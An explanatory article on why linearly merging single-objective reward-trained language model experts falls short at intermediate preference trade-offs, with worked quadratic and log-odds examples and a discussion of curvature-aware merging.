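# Why linear mixtures of single-objective experts fall short at intermediate trade-offs, and the merging methods meant to correct this

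## What is a mixture of single-objective experts supposed to achieve?

Model merging combines the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) of several trained neural networks into one network, without further training. The merged network takes no more compute to run than any one of the original networks. As Song and Zheng (2026) explain in their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, this is its advantage over an ensemble, which runs every network and combines the outputs.

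One use of merging is to adapt a language model to people who want different things from it. A developer trains a separate copy of the model, called a single-objective expert, for each desired quality. The developer then averages the experts' parameters, with weights chosen to suit the user, to produce a linear merge. When one expert has all the weight, the merge is identical to that expert. At intermediate weights, it can perform worse than a model trained for that particular trade-off.

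### A helpful and harmless assistant

Two users of an assistant that should be both helpful and harmless can weigh these objectives differently, so that no single answer suits both. A pharmacist who asks for the toxic dose of a common painkiller needs the number, but a school that offers the same assistant to its pupils may prefer that it decline to answer and point them to an adult.

To train for either objective, a developer needs a way to score it. A reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number; developers usually train it on pairs of responses that people have compared. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with two public reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Both were trained on a dataset of about 160,000 annotated conversations released by Anthropic, and each is roughly 73% accurate on held-out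 data. A high score is therefore decent but not conclusive evidence that an answer is helpful.

Training then starts from a shared model that has already learned language from a large body of text and, usually, how to follow instructions from examples. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters so that its responses score higher. Most set-ups add a penalty, the KL term, that grows as the model's distribution of responses moves away from the starting model's.

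Preference weights, written μ, express how much each objective matters to a user. They are non-negative and sum to 1. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the pharmacist might have μ = (0.9, 0.1) and the school μ = (0.2, 0.8). If R₁ and R₂ are a model's average scores on the two objectives, its value to a user is μ₁R₁ + μ₂R₂. These weights are hard to choose. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who thinks helpfulness is three times as important as harmlessness may pick (0.75, 0.25) and still get a model that behaves differently from what they had in mind. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that evenly spaced weights usually produce models that cluster in some regions of behaviour and leave other regions nearly empty.

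A model that scores 3 on both objectives beats one that scores 3 and 2 whatever the weights, but the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 3) depends on the user. The Pareto front is the set of attainable outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Nobody knows the true front of a large language model, because better data or a better algorithm could always push it outward. Researchers therefore compare methods against the best front that the same training procedure can reach.

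A mixture is usually compared with a retraining baseline, often abbreviated MORLHF. For each μ, the developer trains a separate model by reinforcement learning on the weighted reward μ₁R₁ + μ₂R₂. If training finds the true maximum and every weight is positive, the resulting model lies on the Pareto front, because any model that was better on one objective and no worse on the other would have a higher weighted sum.

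The drawback of training a separate model for each preference vector is the number of runs. A grid with steps of 0.1 has 11 preference vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Xie and colleagues use the first two grids for evaluation. A coarse grid is risky because a small change in preferences can change the best solution considerably. Every extra model also takes up storage and must be tested and served separately. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) instead train a single model that takes the preference weights as part of its prompt. Their method needed 8.95 GPU hours of training, a tenth of what per-preference training took.

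Merging does save computation, but the saving is easy to overstate, because a model trained for one μ is often nearly optimal for neighbouring values. Kim and colleagues prove that a limited portfolio of models can come within a chosen tolerance of the optimum for every μ. Their bound on the portfolio's size grows exponentially with the number of objectives, so portfolios are most convincing as an alternative when there are few objectives. Merging also competes with prompt-conditioned models and with methods that mix the experts' next-word predictions, which have to run every expert for every word. Merging requires one training run per objective, can then produce a model for any trade-off, and takes only as much computation to run as a single model.

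### The rewarded soup

The standard method comes from *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023). The name adapts "model soup", an earlier technique that averages models trained on the same objective with different settings into one more robust model. A rewarded soup instead averages models trained on different rewards. Making one takes three steps.

First, the developer trains N experts θ₁, …, θ_N, one for each reward, all from the same starting model θ₀. For the assistant, this means one run on the helpfulness reward and one on the harmlessness reward. Second, the developer picks merging coefficients λ₁, …, λ_N, again non-negative and summing to 1. In the original procedure, the developer draws many coefficient vectors at random, builds the merge for each, scores it on validation prompts with the user's own reward, and keeps the best. This requires no further training. Third,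 the developer deploys the single network with parameters λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N.

There is an equivalent way to write the merge that later methods rely on. The task vector of an expert is τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, the change that fine-tuning made. The merge is then

θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λ_Nτ_N.

When the coefficients sum to 1, this is the same network as the weighted average, since the shares of θ₀ add up to one copy. The task-vector form also makes sense when the coefficients don't sum to 1. For example, coefficients of (0.8, 0.8) move the model further along both updates than an equal average does.

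Two working hypotheses support the recipe. Hypothesis 1 concerns each reward separately. For every objective k and every choice of λ,

Rₖ(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁Rₖ(θ₁) + … + λ_NRₖ(θ_N).

Suppose that on helpfulness, the helpfulness expert scores 4 and the harmlessness expert scores 2. Under the hypothesis, averaging their parameters equally must give a model that scores at least 3. More generally, on each objective, the merged model must at least match the average score of a system that sends each prompt to expert i with probability λᵢ, that expert's weight in the merge.

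Rame and colleagues present this as a version of linear mode connectivity, the property that performance stays high along the straight line between two sets of parameters. Their version is more demanding than Song and Zheng's definition, which requires only that the loss on the line never rises noticeably above that of the worse endpoint. A helpfulness score of 2 at the halfway point would satisfy Song and Zheng's definition.

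Hypothesis 2 concerns the whole set of merges. It states that

{λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N : λᵢ ≥ 0, λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1}

covers the Pareto front, in the sense that for every outcome on the front some merge attains it.

The first hypothesis can hold while the second fails. If the two experts score (4, 1) and (1, 4) and their halfway merge scores (2.8, 2.8), the merge beats the experts' average of 2.5 on both objectives. But if a model retrained for equal weights reaches (3.3, 3.3), the merge is still half a point below the front on each. A merged front can therefore look good on a plot, curving above the straight line between its endpoints, and still miss the best compromise.

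Rame and colleagues called both claims working hypotheses. They supported them with experiments and a proof for a simplified case, and said they depend on the experts staying close to their shared starting model. Later work has not always been so careful. In its theoretical comparison of merging with other methods, *RecSoup* (Jia, Xie and Zhang, 2026) defines the Pareto-optimal set as the set of all averages of two experts and describes this as a common assumption. Its theorem therefore assumes Hypothesis 2 and cannot count as evidence for it.

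### Preference weights are not merging coefficients

If Hypothesis 2 holds, then for every μ there is some λ whose merge is the best model for that user, but the hypothesis doesn't imply that λ equals μ. Although the two have the same shape, μ is the user's weighting of the objectives, while λ is a set of parameter multipliers chosen by the developer.

Rame and colleagues allowed λ to be chosen by a search on validation data, or set equal to μ when the developer knows the user's weights. Both options came close to optimal in their image-captioning test. Much of the later literature kept only λ = μ. Xie and colleagues describe existing soup methods as setting λ = μ directly, as do Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Merge and Guide*, a follow-up by largely the same group. Lee and colleagues summarise the rewarded soup in the same way. Jia and colleagues instead learn a function from μ to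 λ and don't require the two to match.

When a rewarded soup with λ = μ loses to another method, its score alone is not enough to determine why. A different λ may give a better merge of the same experts, in which case the loss is a coefficient error and can be corrected without new training. Or no linear merge of those experts reaches the optimum, in which case the loss is a span error and searching over λ will not remove it.

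### Two meanings of "linear"

Discussions of merging often confuse a weighted sum of rewards with a weighted sum of parameters, though the two fail for different reasons.

The weighted sum of rewards is a way to state what the user wants, but it can overlook legitimate compromises. Suppose only three models are attainable, with scores (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). All three are on the Pareto front. For any weights μ, one of the extreme models has a weighted sum of at least 5, while the balanced model has 4, so the balanced model is never selected. A weighted sum can find only what *Harmony Harness* (2026) calls supported solutions, and it may miss whole regions of a front that bends inward. *CRAFT* (2026) credits the proof to Das and Dennis (1997).

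The Tchebyshev utility avoids this by judging a model on its largest weighted distance from an ideal point z on any objective, maxᵢ μᵢ|Rᵢ − zᵢ|. The best model has the smallest such distance. With z = (10, 10) and equal weights, the balanced model wins with a distance of 3, compared with 5 for each of the two extreme models. This utility encourages balanced progress across the objectives (*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models*, 2026).

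The problem with summed rewards may be milder for language models than the example suggests. A language model assigns probabilities to responses, so it can in principle randomise. Tossing a coin to choose between the two extreme models yields (5, 5) on average, which beats (4, 4). Jiang and colleagues prove a related result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Under standard conditions, sweeping the weights reaches the entire front if all possible policies are allowed, where a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. But a real network can represent only some of those policies, and, as Rame and colleagues acknowledge, people's preferences need not be a weighted sum at all.

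Building a model as a weighted sum of the experts' parameters can fail even when the user's preference is a weighted sum of rewards. Xie and colleagues give a toy problem with two parameters in which the equally weighted reward peaks at (2, −0.6), while the midpoint between the two experts is (2, 0). Replacing the weighted sum of rewards with a Tchebyshev utility would change the target, but it would not enlarge the set of models that averaging can produce.

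### Scoring a range of trade-offs

Most research on merging tries to combine models that are each good at one task, such as mathematics or translation, into a single model that is good at all of them. Xie and colleagues observe that these tasks interfere with one another, but often not badly. Helpfulness and harmlessness, however, can conflict directly. So can relevance and completeness in a long answer, where covering everything tends to bring in irrelevant material. When objectives conflict, the merge must supply a range of models, one for each μ. Most existing merging methods yield a single fixed model, which Jia and colleagues call a "one-size-fits-all" solution, so success at multi-task merging doesn't show that a method will work well for trade-offs.

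Researchers mostly use three measures to judge a range. Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that the front dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. Front length is the number of distinct Pareto-optimal outcomes in the set. Controllability is the share of all pairs of preference vectors for which every objective's score moves in the same direction as its weight.

Two users are enough to show how the measures can disagree. The pharmacist has μ = (0.9, 0.1), the school has μ = (0.2, 0.8), and the reference point is (0, 0). Scores are written as (helpfulness, harmlessness).

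| Case | Pharmacist's model | School's model | Hypervolume | Front length | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible range | (4, 1) | (2, 3) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Same models, swapped | (2, 3) | (4, 1) | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| One model for both | (4, 3) | (4, 3) | 12 | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, the two models dominate rectangles of area 4 and 6 that overlap in an area of 2, so the hypervolume is 8. Swapping the models gives each user the one meant for the other, which lowers controllability but does not change hypervolume or front length. In the third case, the multi-task ideal, one model matches the best score on both objectives. Both users are at least as well off as before and hypervolume rises to 12, but front length and controllability fall. A short front or a low controllability score is therefore not always a bad result, and a high hypervolume does not mean that users get what they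 asked for.

Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. Moving that point from (0, 0) to (−1, −1) doubles the hypervolume in the first case from 8 to 16 with no change in the models, so values from papers with different reference points are not comparable. Rame and colleagues instead measured the area between the front and an ideal point, so in their results a lower hypervolume is better.

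## Why does the straight line between two experts miss the best compromise?

Averaging two experts with coefficients that sum to 1 produces a point on the straight line between them in parameter space. The best model for a user with mixed preferences can lie off that line. A problem with two parameters and no neural network shows why.

The usual simplification treats each reward as quadratic, a smooth hill with one peak. This is partly justified because every twice continuously differentiable function looks quadratic at close enough range, as Glasmachers (2018) notes in *Challenges of Convex Quadratic Bi-objective Benchmark Problems*. Rame and colleagues use the same simplification in their theory.

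### The optimum for quadratic rewards

Suppose that reward i peaks at expert θᵢ. Relative to its value at the peak, the reward is

rᵢ(θ) = −(θ − θᵢ)ᵀHᵢ(θ − θᵢ).

The matrix Hᵢ describes the curvature of the reward, which determines how steeply the reward falls as the parameters move away from the expert in each direction. If Hᵢ is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, moving the first parameter by one unit lowers the reward by 1, and moving the second by one unit lowers it by 4. Off-diagonal entries describe how the parameters' effects interact. In every direction, moving twice as far lowers the reward by four times as much. The derivation assumes that any move away from the expert lowers the reward, which makes Hᵢ positive definite.

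A user with preference weights μ wants the θ that maximises Σμᵢrᵢ(θ). At the maximum, the slope is zero in every direction, so

ΣμᵢHᵢ(θ − θᵢ) = 0.

Each term acts as a pull towards one expert. The pull grows with the user's weight, with the curvature and with the distance from that expert, and the optimum is the point where the pulls cancel. Solving for θ gives

θ* = (ΣμᵢHᵢ)⁻¹ ΣμᵢHᵢθᵢ.

The rewarded soup with λ = μ is Σμᵢθᵢ, which is the expression for the true optimum without the curvatures. Both are averages of the experts, but the optimum's weights are matrices, so the mixing proportions can differ between directions in parameter space. A linear merge uses a single number per expert in all directions.

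Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* that, for any number of quadratic objectives, these optima form exactly the Pareto set as μ varies over all possible weights. The Pareto set contains the parameter settings whose outcomes form the Pareto front. Toure, Auger and colleagues (2018) show in *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* that, with two objectives, this set is a smooth curve from one expert to the other. A linear merge can match the best model for every user only if that curve is straight.

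### When the curve is straight

If all the experts have the same curvature, Hᵢ cancels out of the formula and θ* = Σμᵢθᵢ, so the rewarded soup with λ = μ is optimal for every user.

If the curvatures are proportional, with Hᵢ = kᵢH for some shared matrix H, the optimum is still a linear merge, but its coefficients are

λᵢ = μᵢkᵢ / Σμⱼkⱼ.

When the second reward is four times as steep as the first, a user with equal preferences needs coefficients of (0.2, 0.8). For rewards whose curvature is the same in all directions, Xie and colleagues calculate in *Merge and Guide* how far the λ = μ merge lands from the optimum. As a fraction of the distance between the experts, the gap is

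|k₁ − k₂|μ₁μ₂ / (μ₁k₁ + μ₂k₂),

which comes to 0.3 in this example. It is zero when the user cares about only one objective.

Two rewards can have proportional curvatures simply because their units differ. Multiplying a harmlessness reward model's scores by 4 quadruples its curvature without changing how it ranks answers. The rule λ = μ is therefore exact only when the rewards are on matching scales.

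In the proportional case, the λ = μ merge is still on the Pareto front, but it is the best model for a user with a different μ. A fine sweep of λ from 0 to 1 traces the full front, so neither a plot of the front nor its hypervolume would show a shortfall. The error appears only when someone compares the merge with the optimum at the same μ.

For other curvatures, the optimum generally leaves the line. With two experts, let d = θ₁ − θ₂ and suppose that some optimum is a merge, θ* = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂. Then θ* − θ₁ = −λ₂d and θ* − θ₂ = λ₁d, so the condition that the pulls cancel becomes

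μ₁λ₂H₁d = μ₂λ₁H₂d.

This can hold at an intermediate μ only if the vectors H₁d and H₂d are parallel. Glasmachers proves the converse, that when they are parallel, the entire Pareto set is the straight segment between the experts. So if one intermediate optimum lies on the line, all the others do too. The condition depends on the curvatures only through their effect on d, so two rewards can have very different curvatures in other directions without harming the merge.

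Rescaling the rewards cannot straighten a bent curve. Toure and colleagues show that the Pareto set stays the same when each reward passes through any strictly increasing function, such as one that squashes scores into the range from 0 to 1. Rescaling does change which μ leads to which point on the curve, so it can create or remove a coefficient error. The same result extends the geometry from quadratic rewards to any reward that is an increasing function of a quadratic one.

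The curve can bend more when there are more parameters. In a ten-parameter example from the same paper, the first objective's curvatures rise from 1 to 100 across the parameters, while the second's rise from 1 to 10. When the two curvature matrices are weighted equally, the optimum takes half of the first parameter from the second expert but only one-eleventh of the last, so no single mixing coefficient can produce it.

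### A worked example

The two-parameter problem of Xie and colleagues has the rewards

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The experts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). The first reward is equally steep in both directions, while the second is four times as steep in y as in x. Since d = (−2, 2), H₁d = (−2, 2) and H₂d = (−2, 8). These are not parallel, so the optimum lies off the line. For a user who weights the two rewards equally, the candidates compare as follows.

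| Model | Parameters (x, y) | r₁ | r₂ | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Expert 2 | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| Merge with λ = μ | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Best merge | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.857 |
| Optimum | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.6 |

In the x direction both rewards are equally steep, so the best x is halfway between the experts. In the y direction the second reward is four times as steep, so the best y is four-fifths of the way to expert 2. A point on the straight line has the same coefficient t on expert 2 for both x and y, so it can't have both the best x, which needs t = 0.5, and the best y, which needs t = 0.8. The user's value along the line is −4t² − 10(1 − t)², which is highest at t = 10/14, or about 0.714.

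In this example, the λ = μ merge loses 0.90 against the optimum. Choosing a better λ, which raises the coefficient on expert 2 from 0.5 to 0.714, would recover about 0.64, or roughly 70% of the loss. This recoverable part is the coefficient error, and the remaining 0.26 is the span error.

This split assumes that the coefficients sum to 1. If they can take any value, two task vectors that point in different directions span a plane, which contains every possible model when there are only two parameters. With the starting model at the origin, for instance, coefficients of 0.05 and 0.65 would reach (2, −0.6) exactly. But in a network with billions of parameters, the plane covers almost none of the space, and the optimum will usually lie outside it.

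The λ = μ merge is also a bad choice for every other user. It scores −2 and −5, while the point (1.6, −0.2) scores better on both rewards, at −1.80 and −4.52. If the curvatures were proportional, even a poorly chosen λ would give a model that is best for some other user.

The merge still satisfies Hypothesis 1 of Rame and colleagues, since it scores well above the experts' averages of −4 and −10. Quadratic rewards of this kind always satisfy it, however large the span error, because a reward surface that curves downward everywhere lies above the straight line between any two of its points.

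### How the loss changes with the user's preferences

The x coordinate of the λ = μ merge is correct for every user in this example, so the whole loss comes from y. If w is the weight on objective 2, the merge misses the best y by 6w(1 − w)/(1 + 3w), and the user's value has a curvature of 1 + 3w in that direction. Squaring the miss and multiplying by the curvature gives a loss of

36w²(1 − w)² / (1 + 3w).

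The span error is 1/(2 + 3w) of this loss, and the coefficient error is the rest.

| Weight on objective 2 | Best coefficient on expert 2 | Loss of λ = μ | Coefficient error | Span error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Near the extremes, the loss shrinks with the square of the smaller weight. At w = 0.05 it is 0.07, so testing mostly lopsided preferences would reveal little of the problem. The loss peaks at about 0.95 near w = 0.42. It is not symmetric, and a user who puts a weight of 0.25 on the steeper reward loses almost twice as much as one who puts 0.75 on it. The first user's merge stays close to expert 1, although even a small weight on the steeper reward should move y far towards expert 2.

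### What the existing proofs guarantee

Xie and colleagues contrast their example with Rame and colleagues' earlier finding that merging can be optimal for quadratic rewards. The two results are compatible. The exact optimality result covers rewards whose curvature is the same in every direction, with each λᵢ proportional to μᵢ times the steepness of reward i. It does not apply to the example because the second reward is steeper in y than in x.

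Rame and colleagues also prove a weaker result that does apply, which is that the merge is approximately optimal for two rewards whose curvature matrices are diagonal or, more generally, become diagonal in the same coordinate system. The proof has three steps.

First, each parameter j has its own ideal coefficient on expert 2. If η₁ʲ and η₂ʲ are the curvatures of the two rewards in that parameter, the ideal coefficient is

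μ₂η₂ʲ / (μ₁η₁ʲ + μ₂η₂ʲ).

In the example, the ideal coefficient is 0.5 for x and 0.8 for y. Second, the best single coefficient is a weighted average of these ideals. A parameter gets more weight if the experts differ more in it or if the user's value is more sensitive to it. With weights of 4 for x and 10 for y, the average is (4 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.8)/14, which is 0.714 again. The remaining loss is the weighted spread of the ideals around that average, 4 × 0.214² + 10 × 0.086², or about 0.257. This is the span error, so it measures how much the ideal coefficient differs between parameters.

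Third, a standard inequality limits how large that spread can be. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any one parameter, taken whichever way round is larger. Let Δ₁ be the amount of reward 1 lost by switching from expert 1 to expert 2, and Δ₂ the amount of reward 2 lost by switching the other way. The loss at the best λ is then at most

μ₁²μ₂²(MΔ₁ − Δ₂)(MΔ₂ − Δ₁) / [(μ₁μ₂(M − 1)² + M)(μ₁Δ₁ + μ₂Δ₂)].

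With M = 4, Δ₁ = 8, Δ₂ = 20 and equal preferences, the bound is 0.617, and the actual span error is 0.257. The λ = μ merge can lose more than the bound, and here loses 0.90, because the guarantee covers only the best λ.

The bound is easiest to interpret when Δ₁ = Δ₂ and the user weights both objectives equally. The best merge then misses at most 10% of the true optimum's gain over a single expert when M = 2, and at most 40% when M = 10. It misses no more than half of that gain, however large M becomes.

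Merging does worst when the objectives hardly conflict. If reward 1 depends only on x and peaks at x = 1, while reward 2 depends only on y and peaks at y = 1, training from (0, 0) produces experts at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point (1, 1) maximizes both rewards, but the equal merge is at (0.5, 0.5), only halfway to each peak. By contrast, when two rewards have identical curvature, the merge is optimal even if their peaks lie in exactly opposite directions from the starting point. Rame and colleagues expect antagonistic rewards to merge badly, partly because such rewards would tend to have more dissimilar curvatures. That may be true of real rewards, but in the quadratic model the loss comes from the dissimilar curvatures, and opposition alone causes none.

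They attribute the remaining loss to using one coefficient for all parameters, and suggest combining their method with averages that weight each parameter by an estimate of its curvature. In the quadratic model, the experts and their exact curvatures are enough to reconstruct the optimum. This is difficult for large networks, since the full curvature matrix for a network with n parameters has n² entries.

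A more general bound drops the quadratic assumption. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, merge two models that generate traffic for testing self-driving cars. One favours dangerous encounters and the other favours realistic driving. Their theorem assumes that each reward is L-smooth, so its slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, and m-strongly concave, so it curves downward by at least m everywhere in the region. For experts trained on one objective each, the loss at the best λ is at most

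max(μ₁²L₁², μ₂²L₂²) / [2(μ₁m₁ + μ₂m₂)] × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖².

The proof shows that the slope of the user's value at the merged point cannot be very large. Because that value is strongly concave, a small slope means it is near its peak.

The theorem covers a much wider class of rewards, but it is little help in judging how good a merge is. In the two-parameter example, L₁ = 2, L₂ = 8 and both values of m are 2, so the bound is 32, while the true loss is 0.257. Giving this user the worse of the two experts, expert 1, would lose only 7.4. The bound also stays above zero when the two curvatures are identical and the true loss is zero, because it depends on how steep the rewards are, not on whether their shapes match.

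### Does it help that the experts stay close together?

Rame et al. and Nie et al. both argue that experts trained from the same starting model remain close to each other, which should keep the loss small. Closeness makes the quadratic approximation more plausible. It also makes the loss smaller in absolute terms, since the bound in Nie et al. shrinks with the squared distance between the experts.

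As the experts get closer together, the differences in reward between them shrink at the same rate as the loss from merging. If the experts in the example move to (1.5, 0.5) and (2.5, −0.5), half as far apart, with the same curvatures, the loss of the λ = μ merge falls from 0.90 to 0.225. But Δ₁ also falls from 8 to 2, and Δ₂ from 20 to 5. For the user with equal preferences, the optimum's advantage over expert 2 falls from 1.4 to 0.35. In both cases, the λ = μ merge achieves 36% of that gain and the best merge achieves 82%. If the experts are so close that the loss is negligible, they also differ so little in reward that there is hardly any trade-off to control.

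In 2023, Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training epochs for news summarisation and image captioning to check whether the experts would drift too far apart to merge. The merged models still performed well. The quadratic model would predict this if the curvatures along the way were similar, since distance alone does not change the relative loss.

A strong KL penalty, which keeps each expert near the starting model, may help for a different reason. Near the starting model, the penalty is roughly quadratic and the same for every expert, so it adds the same matrix to each Hᵢ and makes the curvatures more alike. For example, adding 6 to curvatures of 1 and 4 reduces their ratio from 4 to 10/7, or about 1.4. The merge should then lose less relative to a retraining baseline with the same penalty.

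The better defence of merging is therefore that the experts have similar curvatures, and there is some evidence for this. In *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) studied separate copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for mathematics, code, knowledge recall and two kinds of instruction following. During training, the optimiser Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each parameter, which they used as an estimate of curvature that needs little extra computation. The pattern of estimated curvature was remarkably similar across the experts, in both the attention and the feed-forward layers. They propose that this similarity is why simple averaging often performs about as well as more elaborate methods.

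That finding does not transfer directly to helpfulness and harmlessness. The experts in that study learned different skills by imitating example answers, whereas a rewarded soup combines experts trained by reinforcement learning on different rewards. The estimate also has only one number per parameter, so it leaves out differences in how parameters interact. If two reward-trained experts had curvatures that differed only in overall scale, the best compromise would lie on the line between them, but not at λ = μ.

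## Can averaged weights represent the best compromise policy of a language model?

The quadratic model treats each reward as a direct function of the parameters. In a language model, the parameters set the probabilities of the responses, and the reward is given to the responses. When training includes a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the probabilities of the best compromise by averaging the experts' log-probabilities, whereas a soup averages their parameters. The two operations give the same result when log-probabilities depend linearly on the parameters, which is rarely true of a whole network.

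### The best compromise is a geometric mean

Training expert i with a KL penalty means looking for the policy π that maximises, for each prompt x,

E[Rᵢ(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the response y comes from π. The reference policy π_ref is that of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that π produces. Now define the policy

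πᵢ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(Rᵢ(x, y)/β) / Zᵢ(x),

where Zᵢ(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting it into the objective gives

β log Zᵢ(x) − β KL(π ‖ πᵢ).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so πᵢ is the unique optimum. It reweights the starting model's responses by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

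For a user with preference weights μ, the reward is ΣμᵢRᵢ. Because the weights sum to 1, the reference policy equals the product of its own powers π_ref^μᵢ, and the optimum factorises:

π* ∝ π_ref exp(ΣμᵢRᵢ/β) = ∏[π_ref exp(Rᵢ/β)]^μᵢ ∝ ∏πᵢ^μᵢ.

The best compromise policy is the weighted geometric mean of the expert policies. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds its method on this result and extends it to other penalties.

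A geometric mean favours responses to which every expert gives a reasonable probability. Suppose an assistant can answer a risky question directly, refuse, or answer with a warning. The helpfulness expert gives these responses probabilities of 70%, 5% and 25%, and the harmlessness expert gives them 5%, 70% and 25%. Picking an expert at random would produce the warning 25% of the time. The equally weighted geometric mean produces it 40% of the time and each of the others 30%.

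If all experts are trained with the same β, the exponents equal μ whatever units the rewards use. If harmlessness scores are four times as large, training has already moved the harmlessness expert's log-probabilities four times as far from the reference. Mixing policies therefore avoids the coefficient error that mismatched reward scales cause in a soup.

The formula needs a penalty, as an example from Shi and colleagues shows. Without one, each expert in the example always produces a single answer, which scores 1 on its own objective and −1 on the other. Of two other possible answers, one scores 0 on both objectives and the other scores 0.5 on both, which makes it the best choice for a user who weights the objectives equally. Neither expert produces either of these answers, so the experts contain no information about which is better. No method that combines only these experts and the reference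 policy can reliably find the compromise, whether it averages parameters or probabilities. With a KL penalty, each expert gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference policy allows, and the relative probabilities encode the rewards.

### What goes wrong when parameters multiply

A simple example is a model with two parameters, a and b, that chooses between answers A and B. Its log-odds for A, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's, equal the product ab. The geometric mean of two policies averages their log-odds, so the best compromise between experts with log-odds of 2 and −2 has log-odds of 0 for a user who weights both objectives equally.

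| Model | (a, b) | Log-odds | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 88% |
| Expert 2 | (1, −2) | −2 | 12% |
| Equal merge | (1.5, −0.5) | −0.75 | 32% |
| Merge with 2/3 on expert 1 | (1.67, 0) | 0 | 50% |

The equal merge favours B although the user is indifferent. Raising the coefficient on expert 1 to 2/3 corrects this completely, so the shortfall on this prompt comes entirely from the choice of coefficient. Some coefficient always works for a single prompt with two answers, because the merge's log-odds change continuously from one expert's value to the other's and must pass through the target.

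Suppose the model also has a second prompt, whose log-odds are the product of two other parameters, c and d. Expert 1 has (c, d) = (1, −2) and expert 2 has (2, 1), so the experts have swapped roles. The second prompt needs a coefficient of 1/3 on expert 1, while the first needs 2/3. With a coefficient of 2/3, A has the correct 50% on the first prompt but only 21% on the second. The best single coefficient is 1/2, which gives A 32% on both.

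The remaining error is span error. The derivation above also gives its size, since any policy π falls short of the optimum by β KL(π ‖ π*). Over the two prompts, the equal merge loses 0.13β, compared with 0.18β for a coefficient of 2/3 and 0.66β for either expert alone. The equal merge is much better than a single expert, but no choice of λ removes the remaining loss. A real model answers a vast range of prompts, and a merge of two experts whose coefficients sum to 1 has only one free coefficient for all of them.

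The result also depends on which parameters each expert uses to represent its policy. Changing expert 2's parameters from (1, −2) to (−1, 2) leaves its log-odds, and therefore its policy, unchanged. But it moves the equal merge to (0.5, 1.5), which raises the probability of A from 32% to 68%.

Shi and colleagues produced this effect in a trained network. They fine-tuned two T5-large models, one for relevance and one for factuality, and found that merging parameters did about as well as mixing outputs. They then reversed the signs of the query and key matrices in the last two layers of one expert. Attention multiplies queries by keys, so the two reversals cancel and the expert behaves as before, but the merged models became noticeably worse. Ordinary fine-tuning from a shared starting model is unlikely to reverse the signs of whole matrices, but the experiment shows that merging good experts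 does not guarantee a good model.

It also helps if the experts stay close together. In the product model, the merge's log-odds differ from the correct average by

−λ(1 − λ)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂),

where λ is the coefficient on expert 1. Halving both differences cuts the error by a factor of four. Experts at (10.5, 0.2) and (10, −0.2) have log-odds of 2.1 and −2, about as far apart as before, but their equal merge misses the target by only 0.05.

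Bringing the experts closer together therefore reduces even the relative error here, which it did not do in the quadratic model with fixed curvatures. The two results are consistent because, under a KL penalty, the curvature of each objective around its expert depends on that expert's policy and parameters. As the experts come closer, their curvatures become more alike, which makes the merge more accurate.

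### Low-rank adapters and the last layer

Products of parameters are especially visible in low-rank adapters, a common way to fine-tune large models with few trainable parameters. The developer freezes a large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to it. *Merge and Guide* used adapters of rank 64 for its Llama 2 7B experts, so each product passes through only 64 dimensions.

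Suppose a developer averages the factors of two adapters equally. The merged update is

¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁),

whereas the average of the two updates is ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). Averaging the factors halves the contribution of each expert's own update and adds two cross terms that neither expert trained. The developer can avoid this by multiplying out each adapter first and averaging the resulting matrices. In the example with a and b, this means averaging the products 2 and −2, which gives exactly 0.

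That repair makes the merge a true average of the weight matrices, but a deep network contains other multiplications. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by its own weights, and attention multiplies queries by keys. So averaging full weight matrices does not in general average log-probabilities either.

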